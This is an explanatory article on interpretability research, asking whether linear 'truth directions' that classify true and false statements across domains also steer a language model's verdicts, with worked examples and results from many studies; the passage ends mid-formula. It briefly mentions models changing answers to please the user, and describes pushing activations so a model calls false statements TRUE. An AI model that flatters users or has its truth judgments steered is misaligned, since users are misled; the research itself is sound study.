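# Whether truth directions that classify across domains also steer truth judgments across domains

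## What does it mean to read a truth direction, and what does it mean to change it?

A large language model is a program that predicts the next piece of a text. If a user asks whether the sentence "The city of Chicago is in Canada" is true or false, a capable model will usually answer FALSE. Since the early 2020s, researchers have looked inside such models for where the internal numbers differ between true and false sentences. In many models they have found a truth direction, a line through the space of these numbers with true statements mostly towards one end and false ones mostly towards the other.

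Someone can use a truth direction to check a model for error, by reading where a statement falls along it, or to change the model's verdict, by pushing the model's internal numbers along it. These are different operations, so accurate readings on subjects that weren't used to find the direction do not guarantee that pushing will work on those subjects too. The Chicago sentence shows how the two operations differ.

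### From a sentence to an answer

The sentence comes from a prompt in *The Geometry of Truth* (Marks and Tegmark, 2023), an early study of truth directions. The prompt gives two labeled examples, a true statement about Tokyo and a false one about Hanoi. It then gives the Chicago sentence, followed by "This statement is:" and a blank for the model to fill.

The model cuts this text into tokens (words or parts of words) and turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers, each of which reads the running vector at every token and adds something to it. This running vector is called the residual stream, and its value at one layer and one token is an activation, written h. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (Poulis, Crovella and Terzi, 2026) focuses on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small open model with 32 layers and 4,096 numbers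 in each activation. A forty-token prompt therefore produces 1,280 activations, one per token after each layer. Each truth direction belongs to a single layer.

The choice of token also matters. The activation at each token depends only on that token and the ones before it, so the activation at "Chicago" cannot yet reflect the claim about Canada. Most researchers read the activation at the end of the statement, often at the full stop, where it can reflect the whole sentence.

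At the end of the prompt the model assigns a probability to every possible next token. Say it gives TRUE a probability of 0.1 and FALSE 0.8. The answer margin is the difference of the logarithms:

answer margin = log P(TRUE) − log P(FALSE)

Here that is about −2.1, and the minus sign means that the model favours FALSE.

### Reading: the probe and its score

A linear probe is a simple classifier with one weight for each number in the activation. It multiplies each number by its weight and adds up the results:

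score = w·h

A high score counts as "true" and a low one as "false". To find the weights w, a researcher runs the model on hundreds of labelled statements, stores the activations from one layer and token position, and looks for weights that separate the true statements from the false ones. Logistic regression adjusts w until the scores predict the labels as well as possible. A simpler method, difference-in-means, subtracts the average activation of the false statements from that of the true ones, w = μ⁺ − μ⁻. The two methods generally produce different vectors from the same data.

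The usual measure is the AUROC, the chance that the probe scores a random true statement higher than a random false one. Guessing gives 0.5, perfect sorting gives 1, and a value near 0 means the probe ranks almost every pair backwards.

Reading a truth direction doesn't involve the model's answer. The labels are based on facts about the world, and the probe works on stored copies of activations. A high AUROC therefore shows that an activation contains enough information to sort the statements, but not whether any later layer uses that information. *How High Is 0.6?* (Garg, 2026) proposes comparing every probe score with a floor, which is the score that simple features of the input can achieve on their own. Some published claims about what language models represent hold up under that comparison, while others depend largely on the wording of the text.

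### Changing: steering, ablation and patching

To find out whether the model uses a direction, a researcher has to alter the activation while the model runs and see whether the answer changes. Let d be the direction, scaled to length 1.

Steering adds a multiple of the direction:

h′ = h + αd

Suppose an activation has only two numbers, h = (1, −2), and the truth direction is d = (0.6, 0.8). The score d·h is −1, which is on the false side. Steering adds αd to the activation, so α = 2 gives (2.2, −0.4), whose score is +1. Because d has length 1, the score always rises by exactly α, even if steering has no effect on the model's answer. Testing whether steering worked therefore requires checking the answer itself, not the score along d.

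Studies differ in how they choose α, the size of the push. Marks and Tegmark use the step that raises the average false statement to the score of the average true one, which for a probe along d is α = d·(μ⁺ − μ⁻). *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (Sadeghi and Becker, 2026) instead compares directions at an equal side effect, measured by how much each push disturbs the model's predictions on unrelated sentences. This control is useful because a hard enough push in any direction changes something. In one experiment, they steered three models towards declining to answer. On questions where a model's wrong answer was already shaky, the chosen direction raised the abstention rate by 18 to 44 percentage points, while a random direction with the same side effect raised it by 1 to 9.

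Directional ablation removes whatever part of the activation lies along the direction:

h′ = h − d(d·h)

In the small example, ablation gives (1.6, −1.2), which has a score of zero. Every statement, true or false, now has this same score. Steering tests whether a push along d is enough to change the model's verdict, while ablation tests whether the model needs that component to reach its verdict.

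The effect of an ablation depends on which direction it removes. Ablating the difference-in-means direction leaves the true and false statements with identical averages, and Marks and Tegmark cite a theorem by Nora Belrose and colleagues showing that no linear predictor can then beat a constant guess. After ablating a logistic-regression direction, a newly trained probe may still be able to tell true statements from false ones. The theorem's guarantee also covers only the kind of statement used to compute the averages. True and false sentences about Spanish vocabulary may differ along another direction, which an ablation based on cities would leave in place.

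Activation patching takes its replacement from a second run of the model. Change "Chicago" to "Toronto" and the sentence becomes true. The researcher runs the Toronto prompt, saves an activation, then runs the Chicago prompt and swaps the saved activation in at the same layer and token:

h′ = h(Toronto)

If the swap moves the answer towards TRUE, something in that activation influences the answer. But the swap replaces all the numbers in the activation at once, so it shows where the influence is, not which direction carries it. Marks and Tegmark used it this way, to choose which activations to probe and steer. A narrower swap tests the direction d by replacing only the component along it: h′ = h + d(d·(h(Toronto) − h)).

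### How far did the answer move?

A shift in the answer margin is hard to judge alone, because some models give more emphatic answers than others. The normalized indirect effect (NIE) puts the shift on a common scale. Let m⁺ be the model's average answer to true statements, m⁻ its average answer to false ones, and m* its average answer to false ones after the intervention. Then

NIE = (m* − m⁻) / (m⁺ − m⁻)

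Suppose the averages are +0.7 for true statements and −0.5 for false ones, and steering raises the false average to +0.1. The NIE is 0.6 / 1.2 = 0.5, so steering has closed half the gap. An NIE of 0 would mean steering had no effect, and 1 would mean the model answers TRUE to false statements as confidently as it does to true ones. When steering from true to false, m⁺ and m⁻ swap places, and m* is the average for the steered true statements.

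An NIE above zero doesn't necessarily mean that any verdict has flipped. With the same starting averages, an NIE of 0.25 would leave the average for false statements at −0.2, still on the FALSE side. Marks and Tegmark calculate their NIE from the difference in probabilities, P(TRUE) − P(FALSE), rather than the difference in log probabilities, which can give a different value for the same experiment.

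### Two kinds of generality

A domain is a set of statements that share a topic, a form or a kind of truth, such as city locations, negated sentences or ethical claims. Suppose a researcher fits a direction on city locations alone. The direction has classifier-level generality if it also separates true from false statements in other domains, such as Spanish–English translations. It has causal generality if changing it also shifts the model's truth judgments in those domains, meaning what the model itself treats as true in its answers and later inferences. A direction can have either kind of generality without the other.

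| Separates true from false in new domains? | Shifts verdicts in new domains? | What a researcher would see with a direction fitted on cities |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | It sorts right translations from wrong ones, and adding it makes the model call wrong ones TRUE |
| Yes | No | It sorts translations just as well, but the verdicts stay put when the researcher adds or removes it |
| No | Yes | Its score is useless for sorting translations, yet adding it moves the verdicts; a vector that favours the word TRUE after any sentence could do this |
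| No | No | It captures something peculiar to the city sentences |

The "yes" and "no" entries in this table simplify matters of degree, and a "no" under steering depends on how strongly the model was steered. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) reports a perfect linear readout of truth but no visible effect from steering. In one set of trials, the share of truthful answers stayed between 21% and 23% while the steering strength increased eightfold. Even at its strongest, the steering was at most 8.6% of the typical length of an activation. This is good evidence that weak steering has no effect, but little evidence about strong steering.

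### What "implies" can mean

The claim that classifier-level generality implies causal generality may be meant as a guarantee that every direction that sorts statements across domains will also steer verdicts across them. One well-tested direction in the table's yes–no row would refute that. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) explains that the idea that models store concepts as directions contains separate claims, including that a linear probe can measure a concept and that adding a vector can modify it. The nearest thing to a proof of the guarantee is mathematical work from 2024 that unites these claims, but only at the last layer, where a single linear step turns the activation into scores for the next token. Researchers usually look for truth directions in the middle of the network, where many nonlinear steps remain, so the result does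 not cover them.

The other reading is weaker and more useful in practice: success at sorting is good evidence of success at steering, so a researcher who knows only the AUROC should become more confident that an intervention will work. Testing this claim requires all four rows of the table, because a handful of successes or counterexamples cannot settle it. For example, if seven of ten directions that transfer as classifiers also steer, but so do seven of ten that fail as classifiers, then knowing the AUROC does not help the researcher predict whether a direction will steer.

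Sadeghi and Becker found that choosing a truth direction by its AUROC can give a poor direction for steering. They built a series of directions running from a probe tuned for separation to the difference in means, and tested each for reading and for steering in three models. Across truthfulness and sentiment, the best probes reached an AUROC of 0.96 to 0.98, against 0.60 to 0.89 for the difference in means. For truthfulness, however, the best probe moved the margin between true and false answers only 21 to 64% as far as the difference in means did, at the same level of side effects. Both tests used questions from one benchmark, so the result shows that reading and steering can differ within a domain but doesn't test transfer between domains.

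### How far truth probes transfer as classifiers

Evidence that truth directions can be read across domains is mixed, and the results depend on the model. Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Probing the Geometry of Truth*, fitted probes on affirmative statements about six topics and tested them on the negated versions. The probes scored above chance (an AUROC of 0.5) on none of the topics in Llama-2-7B, four in Llama-3.1-8B, and all six in Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct. Probes fitted on simple statements in Llama-3.1-8B also carried over to sentences joined by "and" or "or", and to two question-answering benchmarks. Keeping only the trivia answers that a probe classified as true raised accuracy from 55% to 64%. Transfer was weaker in two other studies. Bhandari, Harshith and colleagues (2026), in *Generalizable Probes for Detecting Factual Correctness in LLMs*, trained linear probes on one trivia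 benchmark in three models of two to three billion parameters. On two other benchmarks, the probes mostly scored between 0.56 and 0.70, with two results indistinguishable from chance. In *The Confidence Manifold* (2026), probes fitted only on a benchmark of common misconceptions scored between 0.39 and 0.66 on other data.

Some of this disagreement arises because researchers probe different layers and use different statements. Poulis and colleagues fitted a probe on city locations at every layer of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. From layer 4 onward, the probes were nearly perfect on the kind of sentence they were fitted on, but between layers 4 and 10 their AUROC on negated city sentences was close to 0 because they classified true sentences as false and false ones as true. Probes fitted the same way in the middle layers handled both kinds of sentence. Probes also transferred poorly to harder statements.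 A probe fitted on statements that count cities in a list of two scored 0.57 on lists of five, while a probe fitted on the longer lists reached 0.82, so the model encoded information that the first probe's direction missed. Probes for two-step arithmetic stayed below 0.65 on three-step arithmetic. In the early and middle layers, just asking the model whether the statement was correct made the best direction for simple city facts almost perpendicular to the old one.

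Transfer also depends on the kind of falsehood. In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) found that probes transferred well among five types of truth but hardly at all to cases where a model changes its answer to please the user. A probe trained on all their domains together did well on each, so poor transfer from one domain does not show that a shared direction is missing. Probes can also do worse because the signal itself weakens. In *LLM Knowledge is Brittle*, Haller, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) altered statements with typos, unusual word order and translation, and found that true and false statements became harder to separate, even for probes trained on the altered text.

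These results are about classification. Bao and colleagues state that they leave open whether their directions play a causal role, and Poulis and colleagues did not analyse the models' answers.

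## How can a direction classify correctly everywhere and still change nothing?

A probe's accuracy depends on what the model has computed up to the probed layer, while the effect of steering depends on what the model does after that layer. A direction can therefore separate true from false statements perfectly in every domain even if steering along it doesn't change the model's answers.

To make this exact, fix one layer and one token, and let m(h) be the answer margin that the model reaches when the activation there is h. The function m stands for all the computation that follows. For a small step α along a direction d of length 1,

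m(h + αd) ≈ m(h) + α d·∇m(h)

Each entry of the gradient ∇m(h) is the rate at which the margin rises as the corresponding number in the activation rises. To first order, then, steering changes the margin by α times d·∇m(h), which is zero when d is at right angles to the gradient. Over a larger step the gradient can change, and the exact effect is α times the average of d·∇m along the step.

The probe's AUROC doesn't depend on the gradient. Replacing the weights in every later layer with random numbers would leave the AUROC unchanged, but it could change the effect of steering in any way.

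Training gives some reason to expect that directions a probe can read also affect the output, since early layers learn to produce what later layers can use. In *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss*, Wang, Mallinar and colleagues (2026) studied twelve linguistic concepts at 19 points in the training of two small models. They measured how much of the gradient of next-token error (which is not the same as an answer margin) lay along a probe's directions, compared with those of a probe trained on random labels. In the larger model, the real probe's directions had the bigger share in 90% of measurements after the first few dozen training steps. But for parts of speech, that share peaked within roughly the first thousand steps and then fell, while probe accuracy usually kept rising throughout training. So a direction that a probe can read is more likely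 than chance to affect the output, but the probe's accuracy is a poor guide to the size of the effect.

### A copy that later layers do not use

Suppose an activation consists of two numbers, h = (a, b), and both equal y, where y is +1 for a true statement and −1 for a false one. The later layers use only b, and the answer margin is 2b.

A probe on the first coordinate, a, separates true and false statements perfectly. A false statement has h = (−1, −1) and a margin of −2, so the model answers FALSE. Adding (2, 0) gives (1, −1), which the probe classifies as true, but the margin is still −2 and the model's answer doesn't change. Adding (0, 2) to the original h gives (−1, 1) and a margin of +2, so the model answers TRUE even though the probe still classifies the statement as false.

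If the model writes both copies for city locations, translations and ethical claims, the probe on a classifies perfectly in all three domains and steers in none of them. Testing more domains can rule out a probe that relies on some quirk of city sentences, but it can't reveal that a copy is unused if that copy tracks truth in every domain.

*When Does Syntax Mediate Neural Language Model Performance?* (2022) describes the same risk for probes of sentence structure. If a model stores the structure twice, a probe may put all its weight on one copy, and an intervention based on that probe then changes only that copy. The paper proposes blanking out random parts of the activation while fitting the probe, so that the probe learns to use every copy. In the example above, this would lead to a direction near (1, 1), and adding (2, 2) to a false statement's activation brings the margin to +2. The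 difference in means is also (2, 2), so it would steer here too, although half of its squared length is in the copy that has no effect.

### One direction pooled from many domains

Now take K domains, each with its own truth direction u_k. These directions have length 1 and stand at right angles to each other. A statement in domain k has the activation h = y·u_k, and the margin there is 2u_k·h, which is +2 for true statements and −2 for false ones. A researcher who wants one direction for all the domains adds up the K directions and scales the sum to length 1:

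s = (u₁ + … + u_K) / √K

The score s·h equals y/√K, which is positive for every true statement and negative for every false one, so the pooled direction s has a perfect AUROC in every domain. But its component along any single u_k is only 1/√K, so a step along s has 1/√K of the effect of an equal step along u_k. The effect is half as large with four domains and about 0.27 times as large with fourteen.

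A step of length 2 along u_k moves a false statement's margin from −2 to +2, which flips the model's answer to TRUE. The same step along s moves the margin to 0 with four domains, and only to about −0.9 with fourteen, where the model still answers FALSE. Removing s from the activation by directional ablation has an even smaller effect. It shrinks the margin by a fraction 1/K, so 75% of the margin remains with four domains and 93% with fourteen. An experimenter who uses small steps and counts only flipped answers could easily record both results as "no effect".

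In the example, the effect is weaker but never reversed, because s has a positive component along every u_k. If pushing along a pooled direction towards "true" made a model more confident that false statements are false, dilution couldn't explain it. The later layers would have to respond negatively to part of the pooled direction in some domain.

The weakening itself depends on the assumption that the later layers respond only to u_k in domain k. If they instead respond to the sum of all K directions in every domain, the margin is 2(u₁ + … + u_K)·h. Every unsteered statement still has the same activation and margin, and every probe has the same score, so probing could not distinguish the two models. But a step along s now has √K times the effect of a step along u_k, instead of a smaller effect.

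Something like the diluted version appears in work on hierarchies, such as Tokyo being part of Japan and Japan part of Eastern Asia. In *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models*, Sakata, Ito and colleagues (2026) derived a direction for each parent category, such as "part of France", in five domains: locations, people, organisations, organisms and research topics. To test classification, they checked whether the direction that best matched an item's activation belonged to its real parent. To test steering, they subtracted the real parent's direction, added another parent's, and checked whether the model then gave the new parent a higher probability than the old one.

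With separate maps for each domain and level of the hierarchy, Llama-3.1-8B scored 0.75 on reading and 0.56 on steering. A single map for all domains and levels scored 0.66 and 0.36, so pooling kept 88% of the reading score but only 64% of the steering score. When Sakata and colleagues fitted a map on one domain and tested it on another, reading still worked in many combinations, but steering dropped sharply, in some pairs almost to zero. The reading score counts correct choices among many parents and the steering score counts reversals between two, so comparing pooled with separate maps is more informative than comparing 0.66 with 0.36.

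Pooling can't fully explain the gap between reading and steering, though. In Qwen3-14B, a direction fitted and tested only on organisms scored 0.80 on reading and 0.12 on steering. The four models also differed a great deal. On the same items, Llama-3.2-3B scored 0.90 on reading and 0.65 on steering.

### A feature that interferes with the reading

The third way to fail comes from the probe doing its job well. Let the activation be

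h = y(1, 0) + f(1, 1)

where f is some other feature of the sentence, unrelated to its truth. The first number is then y + f and the second is f. The first number alone is a poor guide to truth, because a true statement with f = 3 and a false one with f = 5 both give 4. Subtracting the second number from the first removes the interference, so the probe w = (1, −1) has a score of exactly y and never makes a mistake.

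To steer along the probe, a researcher adds (1, −1), which raises the probe's score by 2. Adding (2, 0) raises the score by the same amount. But if a unit in a later layer responds to the first number, the first push moves it by only 1, while the second moves it by 2. Since (1, −1) = 2(1, 0) − (1, 1), the push along the probe also unintentionally lowers the unrelated feature by 1 while raising the truth feature by 2.

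This example follows one from brain imaging. In *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging*, Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues (2013) imagined two measurement channels. One records a signal plus a disturbance such as the heartbeat, and the other records only the disturbance. The best classifier gives the channels equal and opposite weights to cancel the disturbance, although the second contains none of the signal. Haufe and colleagues call the classifier's weights a filter, which extracts the signal, and distinguish it from the pattern that the signal produces in the data. A surgeon deciding where to cut would need the pattern, because it shows where the signal appears.

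The gap is larger in a second example from the same paper. The two classes differ only in the first channel, but the noise in the two channels is correlated, and the best weights for separating the classes are (1, 2). The second channel gets twice the weight of the first, although it carries no information about the class on its own. If these channels were activations, a step of length 1 along the probe would move the first channel by only 0.45.

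Haufe and colleagues also give a formula for computing the pattern from the weights. For a probe with weights w, the pattern is proportional to Σw, where Σ is the covariance matrix of the activations (how strongly each pair of numbers varies together). For the activation above, Σ(1, −1) gives (1, 0), the direction that truth adds. When both classes have the same spread, applying the formula to the best linear classifier gives the difference in means. *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* (2026) explains that the weights and the pattern coincide only when the noise within each class is equally large in all directions. As the noise becomes more correlated, the weights rotate further from the pattern and the probe classifies better.

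The distinction doesn't imply that the pattern always steers better. If the later unit itself subtracts the second number from the first, pushing by (1, −1) along the probe has the same effect on it as the longer push (2, 0). Which direction steers better depends on the gradient, which can only be found by experimenting on the model. Sadeghi and Becker found that steering for truthfulness worked much better near the difference in means than near the best probe. They explained this by assuming that a push changes behaviour only through its component along the difference in means. This assumption correctly predicted which part of their series of directions would steer best for both truthfulness and sentiment in all three models. For sentiment, however, the best probe steered about as well as the difference in means (0.99 to 1.11 times its effect), an exception they attributed mostly to having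 used different texts for probing and steering.

There is a reason to expect the difference in means to do well at home. If the margin is a linear function of the activation, m(h) = g·h + c, and truth reaches the answer only through that activation, then the average margins of true and false statements differ by g·(μ⁺ − μ⁻). Adding the whole difference in means to the false statements closes that gap exactly, for an NIE of 1. The guarantee ends at the edge of the domain. Write δ for the difference in means; then a direction fitted on cities and applied to translations has

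NIE = g·δ(cities) / g·δ(translations)

where g is the gradient for translations. A high AUROC for δ(cities) on translations doesn't fix the value of the numerator, which could be zero.

### Measuring a concept and intervening on it

*The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models* (Park, Choe and Veitch, 2023) proves that reading and steering are linked at a model's last layer, and it makes the same separation more formally. A model has one vector for the text so far and another for each word it might produce next. The larger the dot product of the two, the more probable the word. A concept such as male or female can have one direction among the word vectors, illustrated by the difference between "queen" and "king", and another among the text vectors, found by comparing texts that differ only in that concept.

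They prove that the word direction can be used to measure a concept. If the next word is either "king" or "queen", the log-odds between the two are proportional to the dot product of the text vector and the word direction. The text direction can be used to change the concept. Adding it to the text vector makes "queen" more likely without changing the odds between, say, English and French. Steering this way must have the intended effect because the dot product of a concept's two directions is always positive. It doesn't affect concepts that can vary independently because the text direction is orthogonal to their word directions.

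In the example with the interfering feature, (1, −1) is the measuring direction for truth and (1, 0) is the intervening direction. The measuring direction for the feature f is (0, 1). Steering along (1, 0) does not change f, as the theorem requires, but steering along (1, −1) lowers it.

Park and colleagues give a formula, based on the covariance of the word vectors, that converts one direction into the other by redefining length and angle. A fitted probe could also pick up correlated concepts that their measuring direction would exclude. If French text were mostly about men, for example, a probe for French could also respond to masculinity. The theorem links two precisely defined directions, each of which a researcher would have to find. It doesn't cover a probe just because it classifies well, even at the last layer.

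### Information that outlasts its use

In the Chicago prompt, the probe is applied at the statement's full stop, a few tokens before the last token, where the model gives its answer. Information at the full stop can affect the answer only by passing to that last token through attention, which copies information between tokens. After the last attention step, changing the activation at the full stop cannot affect the answer, so the gradient there is exactly zero. But the residual stream still carries what earlier layers wrote to it, so a probe at the full stop after the final layer may classify perfectly even though steering there is bound to fail.

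Huang and Chang (2025), in *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, found this pattern in a vision transformer, a network that processes an image as a grid of patches, much as a language model processes tokens. They trained a 12-layer model to count up to ten squares and rectangles in simple images. The model gives its count from one extra token, which gathers information from the patches. In the final layers, a probe on a patch containing an object predicted the total count with over 90% accuracy, but replacing that patch's activation with one from an image with a different count no longer changed the model's answer.

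The reverse happened in the middle layers. Probes recovered the count from object patches only poorly, but swapping in the activation of an object from a two-object image made the model count two objects where there was one. Probes could read the count from the extra token with over 90% accuracy by the middle layers, but replacing the token's activation there had no effect, perhaps because later layers were still writing to it. That swap worked only in the final layers. All these swaps replaced the entire activation, which is a much stronger intervention than a push along one direction, so a badly chosen direction can't explain why swapping the late-layer patches had no effect. The evidence comes from one small model and 20 pairs of images, and Huang and Chang call their account of how the count moves through the model preliminary.

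Similarly, in language models, the layer where a probe is most accurate can differ from the layer where ablating its direction does the most damage. Jiang (2026), in *Refit the Probe*, fine-tuned small pretrained models to track how deeply brackets are nested. In the 12-layer Pythia-160M, the probe was most accurate (98.8%) at layer 11, but ablation did the most damage at layer 7, where accuracy fell by 30 percentage points. In the 24-layer Mamba-130M, the probe was most accurate at layer 23, where ablation reduced accuracy by less than one point, compared with 46 points at layer 19. The size of these drops varied widely between training runs, but in all three pretrained models the probe was most accurate at a later layer than the one where ablation did the most damage. Choosing a layer by its AUROC may therefore mean choosing one where the decision has largely been made.

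### Removing information to see whether it matters

The idea of testing what a probe finds by deleting it goes back to *Amnesic Probing*, by Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020). They studied BERT, an early language model that predicts words from the text on both sides. They fitted a linear classifier for a grammatical property, removed the directions it used, fitted another to what remained, and repeated this until no classifier did appreciably better than always guessing the most common label. Then they passed the stripped activations to BERT's word-prediction step. As a control, they removed the same number of random directions.

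| Property | Probe accuracy (most common label) | Directions removed | Word accuracy after removal | After random removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical role | 76.0% (11.4%) | 738 | 7.1% | 12.3% |
| Part of speech, fine | 89.5% (13.2%) | 585 | 12.3% | 56.5% |
| Part of speech, coarse | 92.3% (31.8%) | 264 | 61.9% | 89.7% |
| Type of name | 93.5% (86.1%) | 133 | 83.1% | 92.6% |
| Start of a phrase | 85.1% (59.3%) | 36 | 94.2% | 93.8% |
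| End of a phrase | 83.1% (58.5%) | 22 | 94.3% | 93.9% |

Word accuracy was about 94% with nothing removed. Parts of speech clearly mattered, since removing them lowered accuracy far more than removing random directions did. Phrase boundaries were easy to read, but removing them did not lower accuracy. Elazar and colleagues suggest that the model had already used this information at an earlier stage. The result for grammatical roles is hard to interpret because removing 738 random directions lowered accuracy nearly as much.

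Across the six properties, probe accuracy and importance were essentially uncorrelated, although six points can't establish much about a correlation. The phrase result also depended on the task, so a direction can evidently have no effect in one use of a model but some effect in another. When the researchers hid the word that BERT had to predict, as in its training, removing information about where phrases end lowered prediction accuracy by 1.5 percentage points, compared with 0.4 for removing random directions.

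Ablating a single direction can leave the verdict unchanged even when the model uses that direction. Removing many directions, as Elazar and colleagues did, guards against this problem. If the model in the earlier two-copy example uses both copies, with a margin of a + b, a false statement has a margin of −2. Ablating the first copy leaves (0, −1) and a margin of −1, so the model still answers FALSE. A researcher who looks only at the verdict would conclude that the direction doesn't matter, even though it supplies half of the margin.

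Jiang tested for such backups by fitting a new probe after each ablation. In every case he checked, the new probe was about as accurate as the old one, so the ablation hadn't removed the information. On two tasks, tracking whether a string has an odd number of ones and composing permutations, ablating one direction in small four-layer models reduced their performance by at most about 5%. Removing up to 100 directions, following Elazar and colleagues, eliminated 78 to 98% of above-chance accuracy in nine of ten combinations of task and model, while removing the same number of random directions eliminated at most 4%. Most of the directions that seemed unused were therefore part of something the models needed. In one training run, though, removing 23 directions left a new probe at chance without reducing the model's performance, so that model didn't need anything a linear probe could read at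 that layer.

Ablation and steering can also give conflicting results for the same direction. In *Causal Tongue-Tie*, Ding and Zhang (2026) asked models about cause and effect in invented worlds where, for example, smoking prevents lung cancer. Linear probes were at least 97% accurate at recovering the answer that the evidence supported, while the models' own yes-or-no answers were right 35 to 53% of the time. Ding and Zhang then computed a direction in a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model from pairs of prompts with cause and effect swapped. Ablating this direction removed 96% of the difference that the swap made to the model's next-token probabilities, whereas ablating a random direction had almost no effect.

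Pushing along the same direction changed the model's accuracy by at most 2.5 percentage points. Replacing the whole activation with one from a matching question corrected 57% of the answers the model had got wrong. So that layer held the information needed to change the answer, but a push along one direction didn't supply enough of it. Ding and Zhang consider the failed push inconclusive because they tried only moderate strengths and few questions.

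### Steering without reading, and both together

Some vectors steer a model well even though one common method can't read the answer from its activations. *Steerable but Not Decodable* (2026) examines function vectors, which encode a task such as naming a country's capital. Adding the vector at an early layer of one Llama model produced the right capital 88% of the time. But when the researchers used the logit lens, which applies the model's own output step to activations from earlier layers, the right answer was among the ten most likely words less than 6% of the time. A vector can start a computation without containing its result. However, the logit lens is less flexible than a fitted probe, so it may have missed an answer that was present in another form.

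For some other concepts, directions that classify well also steer well. In *Steering the Language Axis*, Srivastav (2026) looked for the direction that best separates two languages at each layer of seven models from four families. In a 2-billion-parameter Qwen model that otherwise wrote almost no Chinese in this test, a push along this direction at layer 18 made 99% of the characters Chinese, compared with 3% for a random push of the same size. Pushes towards Chinese worked poorly in the early layers, while pushes from Chinese to English worked over a wider range of layers, and the best layers differed between models. So even when a single direction controls a concept this well, a failed push at one layer is weak evidence about whether a push would work at the next layer or in the opposite direction.

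## Do directions fitted on one set of statements change the verdict on another?

Marks and Tegmark were the first to test this, using LLaMA-2 models. They fitted directions on statements about cities, comparisons of numbers, and ordinary text that makes no true or false claim, then pushed the model's activations along each direction while it judged Spanish–English translations. Some directions moved the verdict almost all the way from FALSE to TRUE. Others, fitted on the same statements by a different method, classified the translations about as well but hardly moved the verdict.

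### Where the push goes in

Marks and Tegmark chose which activations to change by patching them one at a time from the Toronto prompt into the Chicago prompt. In the 13-billion-parameter model (13B), three groups of activations moved the answer margin. One group is at the city's name and probably records which city it is. Another is at the end of the prompt in the later layers, where the model has already computed its answer, since applying the output step directly to these activations gives words such as "true" and "TRUE".

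The remaining group of activations lies over the last word of the statement and the full stop after it. A full stop by itself contains no information about Chicago or Canada, so any information there that influences the answer must have come from the earlier words. Marks and Tegmark hypothesised that the activations in this group represent whether the statement is true, and they fitted their directions and steered the model there.

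In the 70-billion-parameter model (70B), the full stop had this influence for city statements but not for translations, which is awkward because the later steering was done on translations.

### How well the directions sort translations

Marks and Tegmark used logistic regression and difference-in-means on each set of statements. For sets that contained statements and their opposites, they also used contrast-consistent search (CCS), which needs no truth labels and looks for a direction that puts a statement and its opposite far apart.

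The opposites are included to cancel misleading features. In "The city of Beijing is in China", the two names are closely associated and the statement is true. Inserting "not" makes the statement false but leaves the association in place. A direction fitted on both kinds of sentence should therefore depend less on association. The number comparisons came in a similar pair, "x is larger than y" and "x is smaller than y".

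Every method fitted on the two kinds of number comparison classified more than 95% of the translation statements correctly in both the 13B and the 70B model, even though the two domains differ in topic and sentence pattern.

### How far the same directions steer

In the steering test, the prompt gave one false translation labelled FALSE ("fruta" means "goat") and one true translation labelled TRUE ("carne" means "meat"), followed by a new statement to judge. Marks and Tegmark added the direction when the new statement was false and subtracted the direction when the statement was true. The table gives the normalized indirect effect (NIE), the share of the gap between true and false statements that adding or subtracting the direction closed.

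| Fitted on | Method | 13B, false to true | 13B, true to false | 70B, false to true | 70B, true to false |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cities | Logistic regression | .13 | .19 | .55 | .99 |
| Cities | Difference in means | .77 | .90 | .58 | .89 |
| Cities and negations | Logistic regression | .33 | .52 | .61 | 1.00 |
| Cities and negations | Difference in means | .85 | .97 | .81 | .95 |
| Cities and negations | CCS | .31 | .73 | .55 | .96 |
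| Larger than | Logistic regression | .28 | .27 | .61 | .96 |
| Larger than | Difference in means | .71 | .79 | .67 | 1.01 |
| Larger and smaller than | Logistic regression | .07 | .13 | .54 | 1.02 |
| Larger and smaller than | Difference in means | .26 | .53 | .66 | 1.03 |
| Larger and smaller than | CCS | .08 | .17 | .57 | 1.02 |
| Likely and unlikely text | Logistic regression | .05 | .08 | .18 | .46 |
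| Likely and unlikely text | Difference in means | .70 | .54 | .68 | .27 |

A truth direction fitted on one domain can change truth judgments in another. On the 13B model, the difference in means from city statements closed 77% of the gap one way and 90% the other when applied to statements about Spanish vocabulary, which are unrelated in topic and wording.

In the same model, logistic regression on the two kinds of number comparison gave a direction that classified over 95% of translations correctly but closed only 7% and 13% of the gap. All the methods had similar accuracy on the translations, so accuracy did not predict which direction would steer well.

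The methods differ less on the 70B model. When steering from false to true, directions fitted on the sets of true and false statements scored .54 to .61 with logistic regression and .58 to .81 with the difference in means. From true to false, every direction fitted on those sets scored between .89 and 1.03, and logistic regression did slightly better than the difference in means on both city sets. The fitting method therefore matters much less in the 70B model than in the other model, even though the probes classify translations as true or false well in both.

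### Part of the gap may be the length of the push

Some of logistic regression's weakness on the 13B model may come from how Marks and Tegmark set the size of the push. For a direction d of length 1, they use a push of size d·δ, where δ is the difference in means. This equals the length of δ times the cosine of the angle between d and δ, so the difference in means gets a push as long as δ itself, while a direction at a wide angle to δ gets a short one.

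Suppose the cosine is 0.4 and later layers respond only to movement along δ. The logistic-regression push is then 0.4 times as long as the push along δ, and only 0.4 of that length points along δ, so it has 0.16 times the effect. If the pushes were equally long, it would have 0.4 times the effect. The measured ratios for cities on the 13B model were 0.17 and 0.21. The cosine of 0.4 is only an assumption, but the example shows that the shorter push could account for a good part of the difference in effect.

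Angles this wide occur in practice. In *How Language Models Choose Sides*, Balp-Straffon, Hsu and colleagues (2026) gave Llama-3.1-8B conflicting instructions from a developer and a user, and fitted directions that separate the cases where the model goes on to obey the developer from those where it obeys the user. The cosine between the difference-in-means and logistic-regression directions, averaged over layers, was only 0.07 in absolute value.

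Step length can't be the whole explanation, however, because Sadeghi and Becker found that steering favoured directions nearer the difference in means even at equal side effects. Their series of directions follows the formula

w(λ) ∝ (Σ + λI)⁻¹ δ

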